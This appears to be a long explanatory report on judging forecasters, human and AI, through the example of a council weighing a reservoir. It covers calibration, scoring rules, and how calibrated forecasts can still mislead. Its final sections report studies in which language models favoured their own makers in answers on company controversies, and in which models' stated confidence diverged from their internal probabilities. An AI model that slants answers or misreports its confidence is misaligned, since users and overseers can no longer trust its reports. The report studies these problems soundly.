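These are simple programs, not frontier AI systems, so their exact scores aren't important. But the same method scores 0.02 on questions from one source and 0.25, no better than a coin flip, on questions from another. The mix of questions affects an average score far more than the choice of method does. A vendor with an excellent overall score may have earned it on questions that were nearly settled, so the council should ask for the score on questions about water, or at least about infrastructure and local government.

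Errors about rare events are even harder to detect from a track record, so a system with an excellent record can still be badly wrong about disasters. Suppose the council also asks about its old dam, and the system gives a 1% chance of failure within ten years when the right figure is 2%. The true risk is twice the forecast, which could decide whether repairs are worth paying for, yet the error adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. It would take around a thousand such forecasts to notice from outcomes that events given a 1% chance happen 2% of the time.

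### Why good forecasters keep underestimating AI

According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject-matter experts about long-term dangers such as pandemics and AI, along with some shorter-term questions. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a secondary source, reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later happened, while the experts gave 24.6%.

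The forecasters may have been unlucky once. The questions all depend on how fast AI improves, so a single surprise makes all the forecasts wrong. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, a hundred such questions with a correlation of 0.5 count for about two independent ones. On this view, the record doesn't show that forecasters are bad at the subject, and they may do fine from now on.

The other explanation is that their usual method fails here. Good forecasters start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. Metaculus tells its own bots in their standard instructions that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world usually changes slowly. This works well on most questions that resolve in four months, but badly when a fast trend continues for years. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected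 AI to beat the human score on ForecastBench by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. Five months later, the institute announced that AI had probably matched the human score. Those forecasts may still come true, since matching the score isn't beating it, but a straight line that the institute drew through earlier scores in October 2025 had pointed to November 2026.

The second explanation should worry the council more. A system that starts from how often cities have rationed water will underestimate the chance of rationing if droughts are becoming more common. The council couldn't detect this fault from the system's record on short questions, because the climate barely changes in four months. It could ask how much of the 70% comes from past frequencies and how much from an expected change in them.

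### Whether trust extends to questions nobody can check

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that an AI system could build a strong record on questions that people can verify, and that the resulting trust "could even generalise to more controversial and less easily verifiable domains". They are describing what people might do, and people probably will extend their trust in this way, but it is less clear whether they should.

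The case for trusting an AI's long-range forecasts because its short-range ones were accurate is that much of forecasting skill is general. Finding the relevant data, understanding exactly what is being asked and avoiding overconfidence should help with forecasts about 2040 as well as about next month. People also often extend trust in this way. A patient whose doctor has been right about several infections will listen to her about diet, though he may never find out whether the diet helped.

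A record on short-term questions can't show whether a system's skill lasts over longer horizons. A system whose skill fades would do just as well on questions about next month as one whose skill lasts, so no number of short-term successes is evidence for one over the other.

Take the councillor who started at 30%. Suppose the vendor's record makes her 95% sure that the system is reliable on short questions, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that a system like that is also reliable fourteen years ahead. Her confidence in the report is then 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 instead of the earlier 0.8, and her probability of rationing is

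0.57 × 70% + 0.43 × 30% ≈ 53%

If the vendor now shows her ten thousand more successful short forecasts, and she becomes completely certain about those, her probability rises to only 54%. The 60% matters far more. If she lowered it to 40%, she would end up at 45%, below the 50% at which building was worthwhile in the earlier example. The council's vote could turn on a number for which the track record provides almost no evidence. (Its question is also conditional on not building the reservoir, and AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year before.)

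A vendor could provide some evidence about that 60% by showing how its accuracy changes between forecasts made a week, a month and a year ahead. If accuracy falls quickly over the first year, there is little reason to expect much fourteen years ahead. Steady accuracy would be encouraging, though relying on it at fourteen years would still be an extrapolation. Longer contests will help too. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces a competition, open to AI systems, with about 35 questions on events that will resolve by the end of 2027. On the earlier assumptions, that is enough questions to detect a difference of about 0.05 between two forecasters.

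The Forecasting Research Institute has tried something similar with people. The superforecasters and experts in its 2022 tournament disagreed sharply about long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so the results gave little reason to trust one group more than the other about the long-term risks.

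Waiting for a long-range track record won't solve the problem for AI systems. Vendors will have replaced today's systems many times before anyone can score those systems' forecasts about 2040, so the record will cover products that are no longer sold.

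## How a forecaster without knowledge can pass a test

A good record is evidence of knowledge only if a forecaster without knowledge would probably have done worse. Some common ways of judging forecasts don't meet this condition. Statisticians and economists have proved that someone who knows nothing about the process behind the outcomes can be almost sure of passing many reasonable-looking tests, whatever happens. They call such a person a charlatan, but "uninformed forecaster" is more neutral and also fits software.

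### Dawid's calibration test

The best-known test is calibration, which compares the stated probabilities with how often the events happened. A tester can score it by averaging the gaps between the two over all the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gave rain a 30% chance on 60 days and an 80% chance on 40 others. It rained on 24 days in the first group (40%) and 32 in the second (80%), so the gaps are ten points and zero, and the average over all 100 days is six points.

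Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are the ones that actually govern the weather is practically sure to pass this test, given enough days. This follows from his more general theorem about anyone whose forecasts all come from one consistent set of probabilities, which she updates each day on the weather so far. Such a forecaster must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run, both over all days and over any selection of them, such as Mondays or days after rain, as long as the rule for selecting a day doesn't use that day's weather. Dawid found this certainty troubling, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated and a sensible one would admit that she might be.

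The test is less good at failing forecasters who lack knowledge. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated. A tester could catch her by checking odd and even days separately, but *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) shows that this helps little. If the weather instead repeats two dry days followed by two wet ones, it rains on half of the odd days and half of the even days, so she passes again. To catch her, the tester would have to think of checking the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains.

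### How to be calibrated whatever the weather

A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated only if it rains half the time. But Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can ensure that she is calibrated in the long run, whatever the sequence of wet and dry days, if she chooses some of her forecasts at random.

The forecaster has to randomise because an opponent could otherwise predict her forecasts. Oakes (1985) showed how an opponent who controls the weather could beat any fixed forecasting rule. When the rule gives a forecast of 50% or less, he makes the chance of rain 50 points higher than the forecast. When the forecast is above 50%, he makes the chance of rain 100% minus the forecast. It then rains on 70% of the days to which she gave 20%, and on 30% of the days to which she gave 70%, and every other forecast she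 uses is wrong too. The opponent must know each forecast before he sets the chance of rain. If she randomises, he can know her method and all her past forecasts and still not know today's.

The game theorist Sergiu Hart found a short proof in 1995. As Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, sets it out, the argument runs like this:

1. Allow only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and fix the number of days. This leaves the forecaster with a finite number of strategies.
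2. Treat forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker", who decides each day whether it rains and may randomise too. The forecaster wants a low calibration score and the rainmaker wants a high one.
3. Suppose for a moment that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy. Each day she can work out the probability of rain and round it to the nearest 10%. When she says 70%, the true probability is between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, the share that are wet will probably be within five points of that range, so between 60% and 80%. Her error is at most about ten points.
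4. She therefore has a good reply to every strategy that the rainmaker might announce. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, it follows that she has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them, without any announcement.

The last step goes from having a good reply to each opponent to having one strategy that works against all of them. This doesn't follow in general, but it does here because the game is finite and both players can randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who knows how often her opponent plays each move can always find a reply that at least breaks even on average. So there must be one strategy that at least breaks even on average against everybody, and it is to play each move at random a third of the time. No fixed move would achieve this. Foster and Vohra circulated their result in 1991 and, according to Hart, journals rejected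 it many times on the grounds that it couldn't be true.

Hart's proof shows only that a strategy exists, but other proofs construct one. Foster and Hart describe a simple method in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) that requires no knowledge of the weather. The forecaster randomises between two neighbouring forecasts whose past errors are in opposite directions. Suppose the days given 40% have included six more wet days than they should have, and the days given 50% three fewer. The forecaster now says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Rain will either increase the first error or reduce the second, while a dry day will either reduce the first or increase the second. The sum of the two squared errors, now 6² + 3² = 45, will grow on average by about 0.7 if it rains and by about 0.6 if it doesn't. If she had simply said 40%, rain would have increased the sum by 7.6.

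The guarantee takes effect slowly. In Hart's proof, getting the expected average gap down to 1/*N* takes about *N*³ days, which is 1,000 days for a gap of ten points and a million days, or more than 2,700 years, for a gap of one point. For a vendor with 300 resolved questions, the proof guarantees an expected gap of no more than about 17 points, which is too large to be impressive. But the proof allows for an opponent who controls the weather. In ordinary weather, an uninformed forecaster who keeps repeating the frequency so far will often look well calibrated much sooner.

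The method also works only if the forecaster sees each outcome before she makes the next forecast. Suppose she must forecast 500 questions at once, and a coin toss decides whether all of the events happen or none do. Her expected gap is 50 points whatever numbers she submits. A contest that collects forecasts in large batches is therefore harder to pass with this method than one that collects a single forecast each day.

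### Why stricter tests don't help

A tester might respond by adding more checks, such as one for the days after two dry days and another for every seventh day. Foster and Vohra report in their survey that this fails too. An uninformed forecaster can satisfy an infinite list of such checks at once, even one that includes every check a computer program could carry out. Her past forecasts will eventually agree with the data on all of them, but her next forecast may still be far from the true probability.

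The general result covers any test that meets two conditions:

- The test uses only the forecasts that the forecaster actually made and the outcomes that followed. Statisticians call such a test *prequential*.
- Whatever process generates the outcomes, a forecaster who gives its true probabilities passes with high probability, say 95%.

For every test like this, an uninformed forecaster can use a randomised strategy to pass with a probability as close to 95% as she likes, whatever the outcomes. Alvaro Sandroni proved this in 2003 for tests that end after a fixed number of periods. In 2008, Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests without a fixed end date, and Shmaya extended it to tests that use an infinite amount of data (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013, *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*).

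Suppose a test lasts one day, and a forecaster says the chance of rain is 50%. If it rains, the tester can't fail her, because if 50% were the true probability, he would be failing a perfect forecaster half the time. The same is true if it stays dry, so anyone who says 50% passes. A longer test gives the tester more grounds to fail a forecaster, since a sequence of a thousand outcomes can be very improbable under a given theory. But if the forecaster knew the process that produces the outcomes, she could announce its probabilities and pass 95% of the time. This holds even if her opponent picks the process by lottery, because a lottery over processes is just another process. By the minimax argument again, one randomised strategy must therefore do almost as well against every process.

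Even if the test is secret, a forecaster can prepare for it as before if she knows the odds with which the tester will pick each possible test. Foster and Vohra point out that the whole lottery then counts as one more test that a true theory would pass. But no strategy passes every prequential test at once, so the tester should still have some power to expose her if she doesn't know even the odds.

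These theorems establish only what is possible. They don't show that any AI company does this, and apart from calibration and similar tests, they mostly don't provide a method for doing it. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra have described a prequential test that would take an impractical amount of computation to pass without knowledge. But someone who relies on a test has to rule out that an ignorant forecaster would have passed it, and under these two conditions the test alone isn't enough to do so.

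### Forecasts for histories that never happened

The tester can avoid this problem by dropping the first condition and asking the forecaster for a complete theory at the start, which states the probability of rain after every possible history, including the many that won't occur. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, construct a test that uses the whole theory. For each theory, the tester marks in advance a set of weather sequences to which the theory gives a total probability of zero, and rejects the theory if the weather follows one of them. A true theory is therefore certain to pass. The marked sets overlap so heavily between theories that, whatever lottery an uninformed forecaster uses to pick her theory, there are some sequences on which she is certain to fail.

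Those sequences may be very unlikely to occur. They form a large set in the topological sense, but such a set can still have a probability of zero. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge this, and they don't claim that their test will probably catch an uninformed forecaster or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. Nor do they confidently recommend using the test. They also point out that, for any test that a true theory would pass and any finite list of processes, an uninformed forecaster can choose her lottery so that she would probably pass under each process on the list. Their test still improves on an earlier one by Dekel and Feinberg, which relied on a disputed assumption of set theory. No researcher could work out whether some very simple theories pass that earlier test.

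A human forecaster can't write down what she would forecast after every possible history. Someone with a frozen copy of an AI system could come closer to a full list by feeding the copy invented river records and recording what it forecasts. That would cover only a sample of the possible histories, but a larger one than anyone could get from a hydrologist.

### Assuming something about the process

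The second condition requires the test to be fair to the true theory whatever the process is. A tester who knows something about the process can relax this condition. Suppose everyone agrees that each day has the same chance of rain, independently of other days, but not on what that chance is. The forecaster must name one number in advance, and she passes if the share of wet days over the next 1,000 days is within five points of it. Someone who knows the true chance will nearly always pass. Someone who picks a number at random between 0% and 100% will pass at most about one time in ten.

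This works because the rules don't let her express ignorance. Sandroni and Shmaya consider rules that allow all theories in which the order of wet and dry days doesn't affect the probability of a record. These include theories such as "the chance is either 30% or 70%, and I will learn which as the days go by". With a finite amount of data, the impossibility result holds again, even though the tester knows a lot about the process. With an infinite amount, Sandroni and Shmaya can construct a test that an uninformed forecaster can't be sure of passing.

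The council can rely on the test only if the assumption is true. In a changing climate, the order of the record does matter, because a run of droughts at the end means something different from a run at the beginning. But if the council assumes too little about rivers, anyone can pass the test again, including a forecaster without knowledge.

Whether a forecaster can pass a test and whether she forecasts well are separate questions. When the order of days doesn't matter, an uninformed forecaster can learn. If *r* of the first *n* days were wet, she forecasts (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for the next one, and her forecasts get closer and closer to those of someone who knew the chance of a wet day from the start. Sandroni and Shmaya's test can still tell the two apart, because it checks what each claimed to know at the beginning, but a council that only wanted good forecasts could use either forecaster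 and wouldn't need the test. When the process could be anything, the uninformed forecaster passes every prequential test that a fully informed forecaster would pass, even though her forecasts may never come close to the true probabilities.

### Comparing two forecasters

A council that has to act needs to identify the better of the available forecasts more than it needs to certify any one of them. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed cross-calibration, which tests two or more forecasters together. Suppose that on many days one forecaster says 40% and the other says 70%. It can't rain on both 40% and 70% of those days, so at least one forecaster fails. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. If such a forecaster is among those tested, an uninformed one has a chance of passing only if the process generating the outcomes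 belongs to a set that is small in the topological sense.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein instead compare the probabilities that two forecasters gave to the outcomes that occurred. If one of them knows the true process, the comparison will probably identify her unless the other's forecasts were close to hers, which the council wouldn't mind.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, develop a similar test and stress that it ranks two forecasters without showing that either is right. In their example, a fair coin determines whether it rains, and one forecaster always says 60% while the other always says 10%. If it rains on five of the next ten days, the first forecaster will have given that record a probability of 0.6⁵ × 0.4⁵ and the second 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵. The ratio is about 135 to 1, which strongly favors the first forecaster even though both are wrong.

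Comparing forecasters works best when at least one of them is informed, because two uninformed forecasters may both pass. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) notes that Olszewski and Sandroni proved this for comparative tests, even with endless data and no coordination between the forecasters. The paper proposes paying each forecaster according to the difference between the two Brier scores, plus a small bonus, so that uninformed forecasters won't want to take part.

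Suppose the true chance of a shortage is either 30% or 70%, and the bonus is 0.02. A forecaster who knows the true chance expects to earn at least 0.02, because nobody can expect a better Brier score than hers. A forecaster who doesn't know it limits her worst case by forecasting 50%. Even then, if her rival knows the true chance, she expects to score 0.04 worse than the rival and lose 0.02 after the bonus. She will refuse the contract if she judges it by its worst case.

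This works even with a single question, but only if the forecasters are extremely cautious and unsure about each other. Two uninformed forecasters who agree to say 50% will each collect 0.02 every time. Two vendors whose products are built on the same model might do much the same without any agreement.

### A contract for people who can find out

In most of this work, an expert is someone who already knows the probabilities, but Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, define one as someone who can find out more. They cite a study of forecasting tournaments in which people who revised their forecasts more often became more accurate over time, although how often they revised was unrelated to their initial accuracy.

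Under one contract, an adviser receives a fixed payment and names the outcome she thinks least likely. If that outcome happens, she pays a penalty. Suppose the question is whether a clinical trial will succeed. On one theory of the treatment, the chance of success is 3/4, and on the other it is 1/4. An adviser who finds the theories equally plausible gives success a 1/2 chance, so she has a 1/2 chance of paying the penalty whichever outcome she names.

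A specialist can first run a pilot study, which points to the correct theory with probability 3/4. She then names the outcome that the pilot study makes less likely. If the study was right, that outcome has a 1/4 chance of happening, and if it was wrong, a 3/4 chance. Her risk of paying is therefore

3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8

Suppose the penalty is $1,000, the study costs $50 and the fixed payment is $460:

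| Adviser | Chance of paying | Expected penalty | Cost of study | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't run the study | 1/2 | $500 | none | −$40 |
| Can run the study | 3/8 | $375 | $50 | $35 |

Both advisers start with the same beliefs, but only the specialist should accept.

The contract screens out only some uninformed advisers. An adviser who can't run the study but is fairly confident in one theory, rightly or wrongly, will accept it because she already thinks her chance of paying is low enough. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract avoids this. If a contract were a bad deal under every belief an uninformed adviser might hold, it would also be a bad deal for the specialist, whose beliefs after the study are among them. They also prove that if the specialist can't learn anything new, an uninformed adviser will accept any contract that every specialist would accept, whatever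 she believes.

For the contract to work, the advisers must also care only about expected profit, and whoever sets the payment must know roughly how much a study would help and what it would cost. The truth must also be something that a study can reveal. If the trial really had a 1/2 chance of success, a pilot study that could reveal only that wouldn't reduce the specialist's risk. The council could offer its vendor a contract like this for next summer's shortages, but for rationing in 2040, it would have to collect the penalty fourteen years later from a firm that may no longer exist.

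### Why better information still wins

None of these theorems shows that an uninformed forecaster can match an informed one on a proper scoring rule. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) argue that people should judge expertise by the Brier score, not by calibration alone. An uninformed forecaster can always drive the score's penalty for miscalibration towards zero, but she can't be sure of earning its credit for discrimination. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who sees the pattern has a Brier score of 0 and one who always says 50% has a score of 0.25, though both are calibrated.

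The advantage doesn't depend on such an obvious pattern. By the earlier formula, saying *q* when the true probability is *p* worsens the expected score by (*q* − *p*)². This is never negative, so randomising can't improve the expected score. Suppose half of the towns in a region have a 20% risk of a water shortage and the other half have an 80% risk. A forecaster who knows each town's risk and reports it has an expected score of 0.16. One who says 50% for every town is just as well calibrated but has an expected score of 0.25. The difference between their scores for a town has a standard deviation of 0.24, so by the earlier method for comparing forecasters, about 56 towns would be enough to detect this gap 80% of the time if shortages in different towns are independent.

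A council could turn the Brier score into a test by requiring a score below 0.2. Sandroni's theorem doesn't cover this test, because it breaks the theorem's second condition. If the events are coin flips, a forecaster who gives their true probabilities scores 0.25 and fails. A fixed pass mark can exclude uninformed forecasters only by also excluding informed ones who face hard questions. Comparing forecasters on the same questions avoids this problem, because the difficulty is the same for all of them. The comparison can still favor the wrong forecaster by chance when there are few questions, and it can't show that the winner knows much.

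Foster and Hart also show that a forecaster can correct poor calibration without waiting for a full record like Brier's. Each time the original forecast is 70%, the forecaster replaces it with the frequency of the event on the previous occasions when the original forecast was 70%. If the event happened on 40% of those occasions, the new forecast is 40%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the miscalibration penalty, whatever the outcomes are, and whoever makes the correction needs no knowledge of the subject. A chart showing that the vendor's 70% forecasts came true 70% of the time may therefore reflect this correction alone. The council would learn more by comparing the system's Brier score with that of another forecaster, or of the base rate, on the same questions.

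## How a knowledgeable forecaster can mislead and stay calibrated

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can report different ones and still pass a calibration test, just as an uninformed forecaster can. The council's vendor might have an excellent model that gives the city a 40% chance of rationing, but report 70% because it earns a fee if the city builds. Proof that the vendor can forecast water shortages doesn't protect the council from this.

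Economists study such cases as communication between someone who has information and someone who has to act on it. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed what economists call cheap talk, where nobody can verify the informed party's statements and making them carries no direct penalty. If councils build whenever the vendor forecasts 60% or more, and the vendor earns a fee each time they build, it will always forecast at least 60%. Councils that realise this will ignore its forecasts. When the two sides' interests partly coincide, the informed party can convey some information, but only in broad categories such as "low risk" and "high risk".

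In 2011, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow changed one assumption by having the informed party commit in advance to a rule for what it will say in each situation, with the other party knowing the rule. They called this model Bayesian persuasion. The vendor's statements are then informative, but the vendor can pick the rule that suits it best. Even a council that knows the rule and reasons perfectly may build more often than it would if the vendor told it everything.

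Vendors rarely publish such a rule, and nobody could easily hold them to it. But Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, show that a calibration test can replace the commitment. In their model, an expert gives a probability in every period, and the person relying on her compares her past forecasts with the outcomes. As long as her record is calibrated, he takes each forecast at face value and does what would be best for him if it were true. If it stops being calibrated, he stops listening and she incurs a penalty. When that penalty is large enough and the process has stable long-run frequencies, the most she can gain equals the most she could have gained by committing to a rule.

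### What calibration allows

Jain and Perchet illustrate this with weather that stays the same from one day to the next with probability 80%. The true chance of rain is therefore 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. They compare three forecasters over the same ten days, five of which are wet. The Brier scores in the last column follow from their figures:

| Forecaster | Says | Rain after the higher forecast | Rain after the lower forecast | Calibrated? | Brier score |
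|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 80% or 20% | 4 days of 5 | 1 day of 5 | yes | 0.16 |
| Vague | 60% or 40% | 3 days of 5 | 2 days of 5 | yes | 0.24 |
| Extreme | 100% or 0% | 4 days of 5 | 1 day of 5 | no | 0.20 |

The vague forecaster knows as much as the truthful one. When the true chance of rain is 80%, she says 60% two times out of three and 40% the rest of the time. When it is 20%, she says 40% two times out of three and 60% the rest of the time. In the long run, it rains on 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60% of the days when she says 60%.

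Garbling means merging distinct forecasts into a vaguer one that is still correct on average. Jain and Perchet prove that a forecaster can produce a long-run pattern of forecasts and stay calibrated if and only if she could get that pattern by garbling the truthful forecasts. For example, if the truthful forecasts are 80% and 20%, she can't forecast 100% and stay calibrated, because no average of 80% and 20% equals 100%.

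The extreme forecaster fails the calibration test and the vague one passes, but the extreme forecaster has the better Brier score. Anyone who has seen her record can correct her numbers, as with Brier's overconfident rain forecaster, but nobody can recover the 80% and 20% estimates behind the vague forecaster's 60%.

Garbling can also produce forecasts very far from the truth. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that benefits from a reputation for precise forecasts but also from vague forecasts, because unsure users spend longer on the site. The true chance that the market will be in a good state is always 5% or 95%. For some weights on the two benefits, the platform does best by saying 15% or 85%. To stay calibrated, it has to say 15% eight times out of nine when the true chance is 5%, and 85% the ninth time. That ninth time, the user gets a forecast that is 80 points too high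 from a perfectly calibrated platform.

### From 50 reservoirs to 75

Suppose a hundred towns are deciding whether to build reservoirs. Fifty have an 80% risk of water rationing and fifty have a 20% risk, and the vendor knows which are which. Each council builds if the stated risk for its town is at least 60%. People can later work out from river levels which towns would have rationed water without a reservoir, so they can check the forecasts even where a council built.

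If the vendor tells the truth, 50 towns build. If it wants as many reservoirs as possible, it can say 60% to all the high-risk towns and to half of the low-risk ones:

| Vendor says | High-risk towns | Low-risk towns | Would ration water | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 25 | 40 + 5 = 45 | 60% |
| 20% | 0 | 25 | 5 | 20% |

The vendor is perfectly calibrated, and 75 towns build instead of 50. It can't get any more towns to build and stay calibrated. If it says 60% to *n* low-risk towns, the share of "60%" towns that would ration is (40 + 0.2*n*) / (50 + *n*), which falls below 60% once *n* is more than 25.

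The garbled forecasts lose the towns money. A council that builds at 60% must think that a reservoir costs 60% as much as the rationing it would prevent. If rationing costs each town 1 unit, then with truthful forecasts the towns spend 50 × 0.6 = 30 and prevent losses of 40, so they gain 10. With the garbled forecasts, they spend 45 and prevent losses of 45, so they gain nothing. They would do as well with no forecasts, since a council that knew only the average risk of 50% wouldn't build.

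Jain and Perchet prove that someone who always acts on calibrated forecasts will have no regret in the long run, meaning that no other fixed response to a given forecast would have served him better. They offer this as a justification for relying on calibration. The guarantee holds here, because the towns that heard 60% broke even by building and would also have broken even by not building. But it compares the towns' results only with what they could have achieved using the numbers they heard, so it leaves out the 10 they would have gained from the numbers the vendor knew.

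The vendor needs real knowledge to do this. A vendor that couldn't tell the towns apart could stay calibrated by telling them all 50%, but then nobody would build. So a better forecaster can also better steer the people who rely on it.

The vendor also needs to know the councils' threshold. If they built at 50%, the vendor could say 50% to everyone and get all hundred reservoirs built. At a threshold of 70% it could get 60 built, and at 80% only the 50 that truthful forecasts would produce. A council might learn more by not revealing how high a risk would persuade it, or by convincing the vendor that it needs 80%. It shouldn't claim a threshold of 90%, because a calibrated vendor can never give these towns a forecast that high.

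### When a score exposes the vendor

The garbled forecasts are worse at discrimination. Discrimination lowers their Brier score by 0.03 instead of 0.09, so they score 0.22 instead of 0.16.

But a council that sees only the 0.22 has no reason to be suspicious. The vendor is calibrated and does better than the 0.25 it would get by always giving the base rate. An honest forecaster who could recognise only half of the low-risk towns, and couldn't tell the others from the high-risk ones, would produce the same record, so the forecasts and outcomes alone can't show whether the vendor is withholding information or lacks it.

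A rival forecaster who reports the true risks would expose the gap. By the earlier method, about 90 resolved questions would be enough to detect the difference of 0.06 four times out of five. The rival doesn't have to be better overall. If a hydrologist's rough index of river levels helps predict which of the "60%" towns will run short, the vendor's forecasts have left out useful information. This wouldn't prove dishonesty, but the council could switch to a better source or combine the two without knowing the vendor's motives. A rival that also gains from reservoirs is less help because it may garble its forecasts in the same way.

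With 20 resolved questions, the council would probably miss the difference. It would also miss a vendor that is honest about small matters and lies about one large one. Suppose the vendor reports truthfully on 300 minor questions, but on the reservoir question, which nobody can score before 2040, it says 70% when it believes 40%. The lie adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the expected penalty on that question, or 0.0003 averaged over the whole record.

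A proper scoring rule keeps the vendor honest only if the vendor cares more about its score than its fee. Suppose the council fines the vendor in proportion to its squared error, up to a maximum fine for being completely wrong. Raising a forecast from a true 50% to the threshold of 60% then increases the vendor's expected fine by only 0.1², or 1%, of the maximum. If the exaggeration earns the vendor a $10,000 fee, the maximum fine would have to be more than $1 million to deter it. The temptation is greatest when the true risk is just below the threshold, because a small lie can then change the decision.

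A long honest record can help a forecaster who later becomes dishonest. Jain and Perchet also consider people who learn how to act on each forecast from what has worked so far. In their example, an expert uses a "low" and a "high" forecast honestly for the first half of the time, then swaps them. People keep responding to the old meanings for a while, and the expert's average payoff is about 2.5 per period, compared with at most 2 if she had stayed calibrated. Suppose a vendor has called 1,000 towns low-risk and 200 of them ran short. If the next 91 towns it calls low-risk have an 80% risk, the share of low-risk towns that ran short will rise only from 20% to about 25% over the whole record. A council that looked at those 91 towns separately would easily see the change.

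Jain and Perchet leave open which tests would make truthful forecasting the expert's best strategy.

### Choosing what goes into the record

So far the council has seen every forecast, and the vendor hasn't chosen the questions. If the vendor can choose them, it can hide forecasts that are too high on one subject by adding forecasts that are too low on another. Suppose it gives 70% to 10 reservoir events whose true probability is 40%, and also to 15 events whose true probability is 90%, such as a desert town having another dry month. On average, 4 of the 10 and 13.5 of the 15 will happen, which is 70% of the 25. The council should therefore ask for calibration on reservoir questions alone, although 10 outcomes would be weak evidence.

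The vendor can also leave forecasts out. If it gave 70% to 100 events and only 50 happened, it could delete 29 of the 50 misses and show the council 71 forecasts, of which 50 (70%) came true. Every forecast in the brochure would be genuine. A dated copy held outside the company would prevent this too, as long as it included every forecast.

Selection can also happen within a single question, because a language model may give a different answer each time. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case several times, stating a probability each time. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write. Suppose the vendor's system gives answers that average 58%, with a standard deviation of ten points. If the vendor runs it five times and reports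 the highest answer, the reported figure will average about 70%. The system did produce that number, and the vendor can include the reasoning behind it in the report.

A vendor can also influence a council by choosing how to express a probability, without changing it. If the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, a 70% chance of rationing within 14 years is the same as a chance of about 8% a year. A vendor that wants a reservoir will quote the 70%, and an opponent will quote the 8%. Words are easier to slant than numbers, because people disagree about what "likely" means. Asking an AI assistant to convert the word into a number may not help. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites evidence that language models read the same expression as a higher probability when it describes a statement they already rate as true.

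AI systems can introduce slanted framing themselves. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 21 models from seven companies discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies in response to 25 prompts. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable about their own makers' controversies than about other companies', after allowing for how other models treated the same stories. The experiment found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. On a scale where 1 means entirely favourable answers about a model's own company and entirely unfavourable ones about the rest, xAI's models scored 0.15.

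One of the most slanted answers came from a DeepSeek model. The researchers showed it a story about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested OpenAI's data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model replied that the allegation was an unsubstantiated claim by a competitor, and that OpenAI itself faced lawsuits over copyrighted data. A reader could check both points and still come away with a slanted picture. Finke and Casper stress that people can't detect such bias in ordinary use, because it shows up only when someone compares many answers.

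### Whether AI systems report their own estimates

Even an honest vendor may pass on a number that doesn't match the model's other behaviour. A language model may not have an estimate of its own to misreport, so Smolin and Wilder looked for one. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 separate answers, including stated probabilities, bets and decisions. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case could predict all the answers.

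For the most capable models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power that the researchers got from all the other answers together. Weaker models did much worse, and their choices often changed when the researchers presented the same decision as a bet.

This is reassuring about the best models, but it doesn't show that they would be sincere about the reservoir, because these tasks gave models no reason to favour one answer. A model that consistently exaggerated a risk, in both its stated probabilities and its decisions, would also look coherent.

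In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10. For multiple-choice tasks, they compared this rating with the probability the model had assigned to the answer it picked. The average correlation was only 0.135. Models trained to follow instructions tended to state higher confidence than models without this training, and their ratings were less well calibrated.

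The mismatch isn't good evidence of deceit. Many of the models gave nearly the same high rating every time, so their ratings could hardly correlate with anything. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models trained to follow instructions state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the internal probability is often miscalibrated, so it isn't the model's "true" belief. They tested open-weight models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families, not frontier systems. Together with Smolin and Wilder's results, this suggests that weak models are often bad at reporting their confidence and that the best ones have improved a lot.

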